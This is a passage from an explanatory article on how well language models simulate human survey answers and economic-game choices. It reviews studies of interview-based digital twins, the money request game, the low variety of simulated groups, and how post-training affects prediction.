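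The decision trees, a conventional statistical method, use people's demographics and their answers to other questions. They do as well as Claude without using the interviews, though they were trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted, which Claude did not see. Good predictions of survey answers are therefore weak evidence that a model tracks states of mind. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. In one of their examples, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. Inferring this requires general knowledge of people's lives, but not a model of what the student thinks or feels.

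Language models also predict how groups answer surveys only modestly better than simple statistics do. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured error as the share of a group that would have to change its answers to match the prediction. On new questions from familiar surveys, the error was 4.5% for a specially trained language model, 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics, and 5.6% for using the national figure for every group. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% and the specially trained model 4.7%, so using a stronger general model helped more with unfamiliar material than the special training did.

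### Are simulated people too rational?

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which one player decides how much money to share with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Claude's error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the survey answers and two-hour interview, so the interview did not help it predict people's choices.

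One reason was that the simulated players too often chose the option that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues' index of this tendency was 0.013 for the participants, 0.042 for the simulations with demographic details and 0.043 for those with the interview and survey answers. GPT-5 made a related error on the false-belief task, where it did not show the human bias.

However, models don't always err towards self-interest. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of models were more inclined to cooperate than groups of people, and more alike. When Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices, it contributed too much to others instead of too little, and gave nearly everyone the same answer. Some models are too rational in some games, but excessive uniformity may affect more of them.

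### The money request game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) looked for a simple game that models were unlikely to have memorised. Two players each ask for and receive a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, but if you expect the other player to do that, asking for 19 gets you 39. If you expect them to think of this too, 18 is the better choice, and so on. In the original experiment with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning.

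The researchers gave the instructions to eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, 1,000 times each. All except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's answers were spread more widely than people's, and no model's distribution matched the human one.

The models were not playing like ideally rational players either. A player who asks for *k* expects to receive

k + 20 × P(the other player asks for k + 1)

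If both players are perfectly rational and know it, every amount they sometimes ask for must have the same expected value, 20. This gives probabilities of 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% each for 16 and 15. They would ask for 19 or 20 only 15% of the time.

Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest game, a better-known game that tests the same skill. Gao and colleagues found that the models they tested could reproduce the beauty contest game's instructions 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never those of the money request game. Models may therefore seem human-like in famous experiments partly because their training data describes those experiments.

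Telling the models to think step by step, to answer as a human player or to adopt the demographic details of 143 real participants did not make them match people. When given three worked examples, the models mostly copied the numbers in them. Centaur gave varied answers, but they still differed from people's. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the choices and reasons from the original experiment gave answers that were statistically indistinguishable from that experiment's results. Since it had learned from those results, this doesn't show that it could predict people in a new game.

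This is good evidence that the models were poor stand-ins for people, but not that they couldn't predict what people would do. Under the basic instructions, each model had to say what amount "you" would request, so its answers showed how it played rather than what it predicted a person would do. Some models also got the rules wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus sometimes explained that the bonus went to the player who asked for one *more*. Opus also justified its large requests as fair to the other player. Gao and colleagues attribute this to post-training, but a model's explanation of its answer can be false. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

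### Why simulated groups vary too little

In Park and colleagues' survey data, the answers simulated with demographic details had a standard deviation 0.70 times that of real people's answers. Adding the interview and survey answers raised this ratio to 0.87. The lack of variety may mean that the model does not capture how people differ, but it can also result from asking for a single best guess.

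Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile would answer "yes" to a question. A simulation that always gives the most likely answer predicts "yes" for all of them and is right 60% of the time, but its answers have no variety. If it instead predicted "yes" at random 60% of the time, its answers would have the right variety, but it would be right about individuals only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). When a prompt reveals less about each person, more people get the same most likely answer, which may be why richer information restored much of the variety.

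Researchers therefore need several measures. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins with their human counterparts in 19 pre-registered studies, in which the researchers committed to their plans in advance. It measured how close each twin's answers were to the person's, whether the twins differed from one another in the same ways the people did, and whether the overall distributions of answers matched. Twins that all gave the average answer could do well on closeness but be useless for telling people apart.

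The best-guess explanation doesn't account for everything. Park and colleagues found that simulated people were also too consistent. The average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 for real people, 0.36 for simulations given demographic details and 0.21 for those given interview and survey answers. Simulated attitudes also followed political ideology too closely, at 0.57 with demographic details and 0.38 with interview and survey answers, compared with 0.26 for real people. In five social science experiments, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic details and 4.9 times too large with interview and survey answers. A researcher who used these figures to plan a real experiment would recruit far too few people.

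### Missing information, post-training or no model of the mind

A language model may predict a person's choice wrongly because the prompt contained too little about the person, because post-training changed how the model answers, or because the model never learned how people think. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

Researchers can test whether a model lacks information by giving it more and checking whether its predictions improve. Predictions improved for survey answers and personality, but not for the economic games. The prompts for the games may still have lacked the right information. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose also asking participants how they would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others.

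Testing the effect of post-training requires comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) did this for models from 23 families, using 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base models predicted people's decisions better in 9.7 comparisons for every one that the post-trained models won. The paper's explanation is that post-training teaches a model to predict the behaviour people approve of instead of their actual behaviour. These can differ a lot in a long game, where players may bear grudges or retaliate. If this explanation is right, post-trained models should predict decisions in simple one-round games at least as well as base models do.

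*SimBench* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a broad set of tests. Instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions of answers to questions on which most people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement, measured by entropy, increased, and it disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Both results suggest that testing only assistants underestimates what models learn about people from next-token prediction, but they don't show how base models make their predictions. A model could learn that players usually stop cooperating after a betrayal without representing the resentment behind it.

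The studies of interviews and of the money request game don't make this comparison, so we can't blame next-token prediction alone for the models' failures in them. We also can't credit it for Llama's better behaviour in Namazova and colleagues' tests, because they used the version trained to follow instructions. The pretrained Llama in Binz and colleagues' study is more informative. With no training on experiments beyond any in its ordinary text, it had a loss of 0.58, close to the cognitive models' 0.56. But it was also given each participant's earlier choices, and Liu and Ding tested Centaur, not Llama, on the keys alone, so nobody knows how much of Llama's success came from participants' key-pressing habits.

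Centaur tests more directly what the prediction loss favours, because its extra training consisted entirely of predicting human choices. This training greatly improved its predictions but did not give it a human-like memory or make it switch choices reliably when a reward disappeared. The training may have changed too few weights to do so, or Centaur may have learned whatever lowered the loss on the experiments in its training data.

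To show that a language model lacks an adequate model of the mind, researchers would need to find that a base model fails to predict a person's choices in a new situation even when it has enough information about that person. They could give a base model and its post-trained version the same records of how a person acted in several games, then ask both to predict the person's choices in a newly invented game. They would also need to check that the models understood the rules, and to compare them with a simple statistical predictor given the same records. If only the post-trained version failed, post-training would be the likely cause. If neither language model did better than the statistical predictor, but people who read the same records did, missing information could not explain the failure.
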